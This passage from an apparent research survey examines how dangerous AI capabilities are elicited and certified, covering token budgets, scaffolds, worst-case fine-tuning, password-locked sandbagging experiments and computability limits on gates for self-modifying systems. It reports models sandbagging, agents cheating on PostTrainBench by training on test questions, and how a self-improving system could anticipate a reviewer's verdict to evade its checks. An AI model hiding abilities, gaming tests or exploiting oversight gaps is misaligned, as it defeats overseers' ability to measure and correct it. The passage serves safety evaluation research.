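The gap between warning and danger also depends on how testers measure it. AISI puts the horizon for frontier models at roughly 2 hours when a model may use 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) and 14 hours when it may use 50 million. That sevenfold difference is about 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the earlier rate. A developer who tests for precursors with the smaller budget could lose a year of warning.

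The budget affects forecasts too. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, so two teams testing the same models at different budgets could predict quite different dates for the dangerous ability. Anyone tracking what makes models more capable now also has to track the price of running them, because an ability that was too expensive to use may become affordable without any change to the weights.

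### How large the elicitation gap is

In 2024 the standard example of a large elicitation gap came from cybersecurity. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of one type of memory bug in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. A new scaffold raised this to 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent over several attempts. That model is long obsolete, and there are much better measurements from 2025 and 2026.

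Testers usually start with the prompt, meaning the instructions, worked examples and required answer format. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, had a coding agent improve how GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, was given examples for predicting criminal charges. The original version drew examples from a pool at random, while the improved version looked up relevant material in the same pool. Success on the first attempt rose by 25 percentage points. But when the model had 64 attempts at each of the 100 cases, the gain was only 3 points, from 53 cases solved to 56. Most of the improvement came from more reliably solving cases that the model could already solve occasionally, and testers could have found those cases by repeating the original prompt.

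This doesn't always hold once a model has tools. Kim and colleagues also gave a small model a question about who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search query, never found the page with the answer, and failed 128 times out of 128. A rewritten scaffold searched for what the first search had turned up, and the same model answered correctly 122 times out of 128. Repeating the test with the first scaffold, however many times, would probably not have revealed this ability.

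Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds across five models, using 139 general-assistant questions with three attempts at each. Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by up to 28 points when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the difference. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structure on the harder questions. For GPT-5.5, the gap between scaffolds was only about 6 points.

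Allowing repeated attempts and more computation at run time can also raise scores. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They capped each run at 5 to 30 million tokens and let the models keep submitting answers. Compared with the budgets usual in published tests, these larger budgets added about 12 points on both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. They added about one point on command-line tasks and almost nothing on software repair or on medical questions from HealthBench. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and has a wide margin of error.

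Allowing more than one submission raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. This scoring method counts a task as solved if any submission is right, which is appropriate when the user is a hacker who can see whether an attack worked. It overstates the model's ability when the user has to pick the right answer from several. Scoring only the last submission gave lower results on most of the benchmarks.

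Extra computation matters especially in cybersecurity, where an agent can check its own work. AISI and the security company Irregular tested recent models, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8 percent of its tasks were solvable only after the cap rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher cap cost about $10 on average, which even attackers with little money could afford. No model could break into one simulated corporate network, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, until the budget reached 30 million tokens.

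Sometimes more computation barely helps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model hit its token limit in about 81 percent of its failures on a set of hacking challenges. Substantially raising the limit barely improved its results, even though the limit had seemed to be holding it back.

So if a curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", based roughly on the idea that a flat curve means the testers have found the limit. But a flat curve is only evidence that one kind of effort has stopped helping, and another kind may still raise the score. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues gained almost nothing from longer runs, but dividing the same total budget among ten separate attempts raised the share of questions with at least one good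 answer from 50 to 78 percent. Testers need curves for several kinds of effort before they can say much about the model, and even then someone may think of another kind to try.

### Whether companies' results support their conclusions

In 2025, outside critics reviewed AI companies' published test reports and argued that they mostly failed to justify the decisions the companies based on the scores. OpenAI's report on its model o3 contained four biology tests. OpenAI said that o3 was close to the top of what one of them could measure, and on the other three it matched or beat the human experts. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its "High" threshold, which a model crosses when it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, although it said that its models were "on the cusp" of this. It did not explain why these results put o3 below the threshold, or which result would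 have changed its conclusion.

The second case concerns elicitation. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and 0.21 for the model before it. METR had already scored that earlier model at 0.51 on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for the same model was therefore ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said in its report that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. If the set-ups differed enough, that could account for much of the gap between testers, but Anthropic did not say how they differed.

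In both cases, outsiders could not tell from the reports whether the company had released a model with the ability it had ruled out. Some later reports give outsiders more to go on. In 2026 Anthropic published its cut-off scores for Opus 4.6 and admitted that the automated tests no longer settled the question. OpenAI also became more cautious. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions that by August 2025 the company was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

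### Training the model to do its worst

Further training is the last and most expensive step in elicitation, and a developer that has tried it has a good reply to the lower-bound argument. Before OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues trained it to be as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, then trained it on biology, with access to a web browser, and on 264 hacking challenges, with access to a terminal.

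Biology scores rose a lot. On one test of long answers about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused everything, while the trained version beat the expert baseline of about 20 percent. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Cybersecurity scores hardly changed. The change on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every version scored zero on simulated networks without hints. The team also tried imitating a stronger model's successful runs and choosing the best of several possible next steps, but neither method added more than four points.

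According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the trained model did not reach High in either area. The cybersecurity finding is good evidence, since several different kinds of effort all failed. The biology finding is weaker because it rests partly on the trained model being mostly no better than o3, so anyone who doubts OpenAI's conclusion about o3 should also doubt this one. Wallace and colleagues also list reasons they may have fallen short of the maximum, including small training sets, simple scaffolds, and no attempt to restore the biological text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

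Barnett and Thiergart object that such training only works for abilities that humans can supply examples of. Nobody can write training examples of a type of security flaw that nobody has discovered. This objection seems overstated for reinforcement learning, the method used here, which needs a way to check answers but not a human solution. A program can check whether a hack has worked, even if no human would have thought of it. The objection is much more convincing in biology, where testing whether a new design works requires a laboratory and would itself be dangerous.

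### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

If testers don't know what a model can do, they can't measure how much they have missed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team got around this by hiding abilities on purpose. It trained some models to do badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The password revealed the models' true ability, but a second team had to work without it.

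Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden ability, but training on a single correct demonstration of the test task recovered it in every model that was hiding something. Training on other tasks failed, so testers need at least one good example of the task itself. Training on the demonstration also sometimes improved honest models, which made it harder for the second team to identify the sandbaggers (models that deliberately underperform). This is less of a problem for testers who only want to know what a model can do, because a higher score is useful evidence whether or not the model was sandbagging.

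The result is promising but narrow. All the models that hid their abilities came from one base model, and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a lock that people trained into a model may be easier to break than concealment a system developed by itself.

### Buffers and named attackers

A developer can also allow for what its tests miss by using a safety buffer, which means taking precautions at a level of ability below the dangerous one. The measured gaps help to decide how far below. If a developer tests with 2.5 million tokens and the danger lies in tasks that take a person 24 hours, the sevenfold difference that AISI found would put the trigger at about three and a half hours. That adjustment covers only the known effect of a larger token budget. Barnett and Thiergart add that a single advance could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together,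 in which case no buffer gives warning. Even without such a jump, progress uses up the buffer over time.

A developer could instead claim only that a stated attacker with a stated budget couldn't get the ability out of its model, not that nobody ever could. Under two conditions, Barnett and Thiergart largely concede that this is enough for misuse, where the relevant limit is what people can bring out. The testers have to be better at bringing out abilities than the attackers, which is plausible if the attackers are amateurs but doubtful if they are governments, whose skill at this is secret. The weights also have to be secure, since a thief could use the same methods as the testers. The concession doesn't apply to a system acting on its own, because the system might be better at using its abilities than people are at bringing them out.

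Companies still tend to be vague about the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75 percent for linking its elicitation effort to attackers' resources. But it noted that the company hadn't said what those resources were or how much computing power it would use for training. Without such numbers, outsiders can't judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

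### When the system searches for its own improvements

All of these replies compare the testers' effort with someone else's. If the system can look for ways to improve itself, the testers have to match its effort too.

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, measured how good current models are at this. An AI agent rewrote the scaffold of a second model, with limits on how often it could try out its changes, and the researchers then scored the result on tasks the agent had never seen. They also ran five existing scaffolds with the same second model. The table converts their reported gains back into scores:

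| Task set | Starting scaffold | Best average from an AI optimiser | Best existing scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about office documents | 34% | 78% | 73% |
| Research in a fixed collection | 46% | 76% | 70% |
| Command-line tasks | 24% | 45% | 61% |
| General-assistant questions | 0% (deliberately broken) | 45% | 51% |

A tester who used only the starting scaffolds would have been badly wrong about all four, but one who tried the five existing scaffolds would have come within about six points of the AI's result or beaten it. So at this budget, careful human testers could still roughly match the AI.

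There is less to gain when the starting scaffold is already good. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) describes an automated search on 89 command-line tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same model that went from 34 to 78 percent on office documents. The search began with an established scaffold that scored 70.8 percent, and none of ten rewritten versions did better. But ten versions is a small search, and Ursekar and colleagues found that newer models are generally better optimisers, so a buffer based on last year's gains may be too small for this year's models.

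Testers can include the search for improvements in the test itself. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an agent built on a 2024 open model computing equivalent to eight hours on one high-end chip, and no outside help. The agent could revise its own prompts and workflow, train on its own successful attempts, and try again after failing. Its success rate on 36 challenges from a high-school hacking competition rose by more than 40 percent relative to its starting rate. Some of these methods work only when the attacker can start over, and a live system may lock the account after a few failures. How much improvement testers should allow for therefore depends on the target.

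Tests can still support a claim limited to a stated budget, such as that a system given a set number of hours of computing to improve itself, and then a set number of attempts, succeeds less often than a stated rate. The system has to cooperate and really use the budget during the test. The claim also assumes that the system can't get more computing power later, but an agent that can break into other companies' servers might be able to.

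Fine-tuning by the testers remains useful as long as they, with the model's help, can train it at least as well as it could train itself. Their advantage may be shrinking. The agents in *PostTrainBench* had ten hours on one chip to train a small model without human help, and some cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. By November 2026, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) was producing tasks in bulk to train models to do this kind of work.

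Self-improvement most weakens the evidence from experiments with hidden abilities. These experiments show that testers can recover an ability already in the weights, but they have no bearing on abilities the system acquires later. Barnett and Thiergart say that people should no longer think of a system able to teach itself new skills as having a fixed set of capabilities. If such systems also do most of the research, the people choosing the tests may not understand the work well enough to know which abilities to look for.

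## The view that no fixed test can certify a system that changes itself

The claim that a system has an ability and the claim that it lacks one have different logical forms. Let Act(S, x, b) mean that system S carries out the dangerous act when someone gives it input x and a budget b of computation. Then:

- Presence: for some x and some b, Act(S, x, b).
- Absence: for every x and every b, not Act(S, x, b).

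A single success proves that a system has an ability, and anyone who doubts it can rerun the system on the same input with the same budget. No number of failures can prove that the system lacks the ability, because that claim also covers the inputs and budgets nobody tried.

The bounded view avoids this problem by limiting the claim to a low success rate on inputs like those in the test. That doesn't help much if someone can choose the input. In the experiments with hidden abilities, for example, the models did badly unless the prompt contained a password. Someone sampling prompts at random would practically never type the password and so would measure a success rate near zero, while anyone who knew it would get the full ability.

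A finite set of inputs can still be too large to test in full. If every prompt is exactly 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 possible prompts. A tester who had run a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^26.

In principle the question is still decidable, meaning that some procedure always ends with the right answer. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network with a fixed amount of computation and L-bit inputs has 2^L possible inputs, so a tester with unlimited time could check them all. But this guarantee can be lost if a developer turns the model into an agent by feeding its output back in until it produces a stop signal, because it may never produce one.

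An agent with files and tools can be as powerful as any computer. A language model that reads texts of limited length is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. But Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, connected to a read-write memory and with its weights unchanged, could simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) reaches the same result without external memory, by allowing the model an unlimited chain of thought. So theorems about arbitrary programs also apply to such agents, at least if one ignores the limits on their memory and running time.

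### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A tester can run a program and learn the answer if it stops, but a program that is still running after a year may still stop later.

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure that always finishes can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

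A question about whether a program stops can be turned into a question about almost any other behaviour. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that must never open a safe. Take any program M and write a new one that first runs M and then opens the safe. The new program opens the safe if and only if M stops, so a perfect test for opening the safe would also decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Pérez-Acle takes this step from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), who used it in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* to argue that strict containment of a superintelligence is infeasible.

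Programs of this kind can be short and easy to read. One of Pérez-Acle's goes through the even numbers and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is therefore safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared. It passed every test of up to a million steps, the longest of which checked even numbers up to about 2 million. A similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001, so the test could catch violations that came early enough.

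Rice's theorem applies only to a program's behaviour, so a tester can still easily check that its text contains no instruction to open the safe. The theorem also rules out only a procedure that is right about every program, so people can still prove how some particular programs behave.

An agent that can run any program will do whatever a computer can do if the prompt contains the right program, so a claim that it lacks an ability on all inputs is false. A useful claim has to limit the inputs, perhaps to prompts that a novice could write. Rice's theorem still applies to this narrower claim, since doing the act on some prompt from a given list is also a property of behaviour.

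### A program that does the opposite of the verdict

Moser and colleagues apply this reasoning to the gate that accepts or rejects updates to an AI agent. Each agent has a true score, which may be impossible to compute. In the main proof, the score is 1 if the agent stops on a fixed input and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate receives the code of the current agent and its proposed replacement, and always returns a verdict. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them.

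Their first theorem is that no gate can be both. Suppose the current agent outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now write a candidate that does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the current agent and on a copy of the candidate's own code.
2. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, the candidate outputs 1.

If the gate accepts this candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no better than the current agent, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1 and would have been a real improvement, so the gate isn't complete. Since the gate always accepts or rejects, it must fail in one of these ways. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs that work with their own code, as this candidate does, exist.

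The same trick works against a test for a dangerous ability. The candidate carries out the dangerous act if the test clears it and otherwise does nothing, so the test either certifies a dangerous program or rejects one that never does any harm.

In practice, rejecting the program would be sensible, because it still contains instructions for the dangerous act, and a thief could delete the check and use them. Rice's theorem concerns what a program does as written, but a capability claim often has to cover what people could get a system to do by modifying it. Such a claim depends on the code as well as the behaviour, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. The claim is hardly easier to certify, though, since the tester also has to consider every modification.

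Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. For a given current agent, whether a candidate is better depends only on the candidate's behaviour, so no gate can always judge it correctly. They add an explicit program that defeats any given gate, as well as a result about search that Rice's theorem doesn't provide.

No search procedure can find an improvement every time one exists, even if it receives the code of the program that generates the candidates. This holds even though search looks easier than certification, since a developer needs only one good update rather than a verdict on every candidate. For any given procedure, Moser and colleagues build a generator whose first candidate outputs 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 if it doesn't. All the other candidates are copies of the current agent. If the procedure picks the first candidate,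 that candidate outputs 0 and is worthless. If it picks a copy or nothing, the first candidate outputs 1 and the procedure has missed the only improvement. They provide computer-checked versions of both proofs.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every pair of agents. If it stops however the coins fall, it can use only finitely many sequences of flips on each pair. A deterministic program could try them all, add up the probabilities of those that lead to acceptance, and accept if the total is at least one half. That program would be sound and complete, which the first theorem rules out.

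Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to write the candidate that defeats it, but the gate would still be wrong about that candidate. A gate with a memory is no better, because for every state it can be in, some candidate defeats it. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, since the combination is no longer a fixed program, but they also don't show that people would judge any better.

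A developer could also have another AI system judge the first one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that this leaves the problem unsolved, because a supervisor too weak to represent everything the system can do will miss some violations, and a supervisor strong enough to do so is also a system that nobody can certify in general.

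### What a time limit restores

Guarantees come back when everyone agrees on limits. Suppose the score depends only on what an agent does in its first T steps, and the gate considers only a fixed number of candidates. The gate can then run each one for T steps and look at the result. Moser and colleagues prove that this finds an improvement whenever the list contains one and never returns anything else, as long as improvement means a higher score within the time limit. (There has to be a limit on generating the candidates as well.)

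The program that does the opposite no longer works, because it has to run the gate first. The gate uses up to T steps on each candidate, so running it takes more than T steps. The candidate therefore hasn't finished when its time runs out, and it scores 0.

The claim about Model M has limits of this kind, so Rice's theorem does not prevent testing that snapshot on a fixed list of assignments, though the cost may. The claim is also supposed to hold for three months while the scaffold improves, which is harder to establish.

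Repeated updates cause trouble even within the limits. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which each one raises the score within the time limit and lowers the true score. With ten tasks it looks like this:

| Updates so far | Solved within the limit | Solved too late | Failed | Tested score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
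| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one slow success and turns another into a failure. A gate that measures the tested score perfectly will accept all five updates, without any of the agents trying to fool it.

For a dangerous ability, the worrying change is from the bottom of the table to the top. If the ten tasks are parts of a cyberattack, the number the agent can complete doubles from five to ten, but the number of successes the test can detect falls from five to zero, so a tester would report that the danger had gone.

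The chain is contrived, because the agents deliberately idle until the time limit passes. But a test with a limit can miss real abilities in the same way, as AISI's cyber tests with larger token budgets showed. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger budget, which would reveal successes that come after the usual limit. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the system proposing the updates adapts to the schedule of these checks.

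### Violations can be confirmed, compliance can't

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that decides whether programs written by an AI assistant may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and take any amount of time, but it must back every verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. If the verdict is that a program opens the safe, the certificate is the number of steps the program takes to open it. A checker runs the program for that many steps to see whether the safe opens.

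Pérez-Acle asks which verdicts such certificates can support under three rules:

| Rule | Certificates for all violations? | Certificates for all compliant programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The first row matches the difference between presence and absence. The other two rules are harder because we may never be certain even when a program violates them. If one report is shorter than the other, the program may have leaked the secret, or it may just be slower at writing that report. A request that has gone unanswered for a year may still get an answer.

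All three cases follow from a general result about rules that concern only visible behaviour. Certificates can cover a whole category of programs only if, for each program in it, some finite record of events shows that the program belongs there, whatever happens next. Pérez-Acle adapts this result from the Rice–Shapiro theorem, a refinement of Rice's theorem. Under a prohibition, a program that never does anything visible counts as safe, but no finite record of inactivity shows that it will stay inactive. A rule that requires a visible act, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else, is easier to certify because a record of the act shows that the program has complied.

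Adding more rules does not close the gap either. For any set of rules that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle writes a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and opens the safe if it finds one. No such certificate can exist, because the program would find it and open the safe, and the rules would have certified an unsafe program. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe but uncertified. The program can also be small. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the extra code came to fewer than 950 characters.

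If programs are limited to T steps and there are finitely many requests to check, all three rules are decidable. But an always-correct checker can't be much faster than running the program, because on some programs it must take close to T steps, up to a constant factor. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the checker finishes early enough, the program has time to make the verdict wrong.

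Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, writing a program against each. Only the checker that ran the program for the full limit was always right. The checker that stopped halfway and the one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction were wrong every time.

If a method can correctly determine whether any possible agent will commit a forbidden act within a year of operation, a developer should expect it to take about a year of computation for some agents. The developer could do as well by running the agent in an isolated environment and blocking the forbidden act if the agent attempts it.

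### Real computers are finite

Every real computer has limited memory, which seems to make theorems about unlimited computation irrelevant. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2^m steps, it must repeat a state, and from then on it cycles through the same states. A tester could in principle wait for the repetition and then know everything the machine will ever do.

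But one kilobyte of memory allows about 10^2,466 states. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always correct must take on the order of 2^m steps for some programs that use m bits of memory, and needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. Such a checker is therefore possible in principle, but it can require so much computation that the developer is little better off in practice.

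Gumbau Mezquita also replies that a tester can check one finite machine, but a self-improving system will turn into others. Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) shows that no procedure can always decide whether a property holds across all finite configurations. This reply seems less useful, because a developer only has to certify the machines its system could become, and it may be able to restrict those.

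### Whether a certificate survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita proves that even if a developer has certified the current version, no general procedure can tell in advance whether the certified property will survive the next self-modification. He treats a modification as a rule that turns one program into another. If the rule's effect on behaviour depends only on the old program's behaviour, then whether the certified property survives also depends only on that behaviour. Rice's theorem therefore applies again, as long as the modification breaks the property in some cases and not in others.

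He also describes a system that passes every test in a growing series. After round t, the tester has inputs 0 to t, and the system is right on all of them and wrong on all later inputs. When the tester adds the next input, the system changes to get that one right too. A system that never changed could also pass a finite test and fail on all other inputs, but the tester would expose the failure by adding one of those inputs, which self-modification prevents.

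Gumbau Mezquita concludes from these results that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. The theorem doesn't support a conclusion this strong. It rules out a single procedure that works for all systems, but it still allows a proof about a particular system that keeps changing in limited ways. Melo and colleagues propose getting such proofs by starting with components that have a proven property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property. The approach is plausible for small, well-understood components, but it's hard to see how anyone would prove that retraining a large language model preserves such a property.

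If the system itself has to supply the proof, it faces another limit, the Löbian obstacle. A consistent formal system that can express arithmetic can't prove its own soundness, so an agent can't fully certify a successor that relies on the same reasoning. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this obstacle and Rice's theorem as limiting self-improvement but not ruling it out, and accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period instead of full certification.

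### Cautious gates and typical programs

None of these theorems rules out a gate that never accepts a bad update but often rejects good ones. In the trivial case, it rejects everything. A more useful gate accepts an update only if it comes with a proof. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the change will help. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate rejects infinitely many real improvements, but a developer might accept that loss.

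The Linux operating system already has a cautious gate for small extension programs. It accepts only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. For AI models, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* reports a proof-based gate for changes to GPT-2, a small, old language model. The gate accepted about 35 percent of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, assuming certain estimates about the model were right.

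A cautious test can reject many safe machines or leave only a few programs undecided. Pérez-Acle tried the simplest safe rule on very small finite machines, admitting a machine only if the forbidden act appeared nowhere in it. This rule admitted 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five. Better methods, which give a verdict only when it is proven, determined whether the program was safe for 98.2 percent of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions.

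The theorems are also about the worst case. To see how often the problem arises by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 percent were unsafe, and most of those broke the rule within a few steps. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

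The rule about secrets gave a different result. Some programs publish the same endless report for both secrets, but at different speeds. Wherever the test stops, one report is longer, so the test wrongly rejects the program. At every limit from 64 steps up, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of compliant programs, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle to certifying safety comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

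*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proves that, in one common model of computation, a simple procedure can tell whether a program stops for almost all programs. The procedure works because nearly all random programs in that model quickly run off the end of their memory tape. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) shows that in many other models, the share of hard programs doesn't shrink to zero as programs get longer.

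The answer thus depends on how one counts programs, and none of these ways of counting reflects how developers produce AI agents. Developers generate many versions and keep the ones that score well. If they select on the same test they later use to certify the system, programs that wrongly pass could make up a large share of the versions they keep, even if such programs were rare at first.

Valmari also notes that no program is hard for every tester. Once people find a program that a tester gets wrong, they can add the right answer to the tester, but the improved tester will be wrong about some other program. This is perhaps the most defensible form of the view. The objection is to keeping the test fixed, so people who keep improving the test might still stay ahead of a particular system.

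### When a self-improving system resembles the worst case

The programs in these proofs can determine the gate's verdict in advance and act where the gate doesn't check. A real system comes closer to this worst case as it gains both abilities.

Moser and colleagues describe three ways a system that proposes updates could learn about the reviewer's verdict. It may be able to query the reviewer directly, see which earlier proposals were accepted, or read the reviewer's comments and scores. It doesn't need the reviewer's code, because a good guess at the verdict is enough. Splitting the work between several models doesn't avoid the problem, since the theorems apply to the whole pipeline as one program.

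A system also doesn't have to intend any of this. If it generates thousands of changes and keeps those that pass, it will keep any change that merely moves a failure out of the test's reach. (Models have also gamed tests in more deliberate ways, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.)

Knowing the verdict is of little use to the system on inputs that the gate runs, because the gate records what the system does. It becomes useful if the system can act later, on other inputs, or with more computation than the tester allowed. A chatbot with short conversations and a fixed time limit has few opportunities to do this, while an agent that runs for months, writes its own prompts and can buy more computing power has many.

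The problem is worse if the system changes faster than it can be tested. If a full test takes a month and the system changes every day, the developer must either hold back each new version until the test is finished or run untested versions. Gumbau Mezquita calls the second case an uncertified window.

A developer that adjusts prompts by hand without looking at the test, and uses each test only once, is far from the worst case. A laboratory whose models write their successors, help build the tests and see the results of every round is much closer to it. Keeping the test secret from the models would block the program that does the opposite of the verdict. It would not stop the drift in the table of ten tasks, because that drift can occur without the models knowing the test. Larger retests would catch the drift, but only up to the new time limit.

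## The view that each change should be certified instead of the system

The theorems about arbitrary programs do not rule out a cautious gate, and some researchers want to base the whole safety argument on one. The developer starts from a system it has already accepted, and every later change must pass the gate before it takes effect. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) covers agents that rewrite their harness, the software around a model, and describes the goal as a harness that "changes only when it can justify the change".

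The argument works like a proof by induction. If the starting system lacks the dangerous ability and no accepted change adds it, every later version lacks it too. The gate only has to check the changes that the system actually proposes, instead of every system it could become. The starting system still needs its own evidence, such as a bounded test, and the two risks of error add up, so a 5 percent risk for the starting system and a 5 percent risk for all the changes together can make the total as high as 10 percent.

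### An error budget for a long series

Suppose a gate has a 1 percent chance of accepting each dangerous change, independently of the others. If all of 100 proposed changes are dangerous, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If only ten are dangerous, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Developers rarely know how many are dangerous, so a guarantee has to cover the case where all of them are.

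The usual solution is an error budget. The developer gives step k a permitted chance of false acceptance, α_k, and chooses these so that they add up to at most 5 percent. The chance of any false acceptance can't exceed the sum, even if the steps depend on each other. Equal shares work if the developer knows when the series will end. Otherwise the shares have to shrink fast enough for an infinite series to have a finite total. One choice is to make them proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... adds up to π²/6, this gives

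α_k = 0.05 × 6/(π²k²) ≈ 0.0304/k²

Suppose that a change counts as dangerous if it produces a system with a success rate of 1 percent or more, and that the gate accepts a change only if the system fails every trial. By the zero-event bound, step k needs ln α_k / ln 0.99 trials without a success. The last column of the table gives the chance that the gate accepts a harmless change, meaning one that produces a system with a success rate of 0.1 percent.

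| Step | Permitted chance of false acceptance | Clean trials needed | Chance of accepting a harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 33 | 348 | 71% |
| 10 | 1 in 3,290 | 806 | 45% |
| 100 | 1 in 329,000 | about 1,264 | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 33 trillion | about 3,100 | 5% |

The tests have to grow as the number of steps increases, but only by about 458 trials for every tenfold increase. A gate that stayed at 348 trials would have a 95 percent chance of letting through at least one of 100 dangerous changes, and it would almost certainly fail over an endless series of dangerous proposals. The trials within each step also have to be independent.

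The first 100 steps take about 107,000 trials in total. A developer that knew in advance it would stop at 100 could use equal shares and would need about 76,000, so leaving the series open-ended requires roughly 40 percent more trials. Running this many is feasible for short prompts but not for week-long research assignments like those in the claim about Model M, where even the 348 trials of step 1 are probably too many to run.

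### Scrivens's two conditions

The last column of the table is a problem, because a gate that becomes stricter also rejects more harmless changes. Arsenios Scrivens, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks when a gate can keep its total risk bounded without eventually bringing improvement to a halt. Let δ_n be the chance that the gate accepts change n if it is unsafe, and u_n the chance that it accepts if the change is safe. Scrivens requires two things:

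- The sum of all the δ_n is finite, so the total risk is bounded.
- The sum of all the u_n is infinite, so the system never runs out of accepted improvements.

The second condition excludes the trivial gate that rejects everything.

The conflict comes from overlap. The gate takes some measurements of a proposed change and accepts if they fall in a certain region. If safe and unsafe changes can produce the same measurements, shrinking the region to keep out unsafe changes also keeps out safe ones. Scrivens uses a standard inequality (Hölder's) to show that

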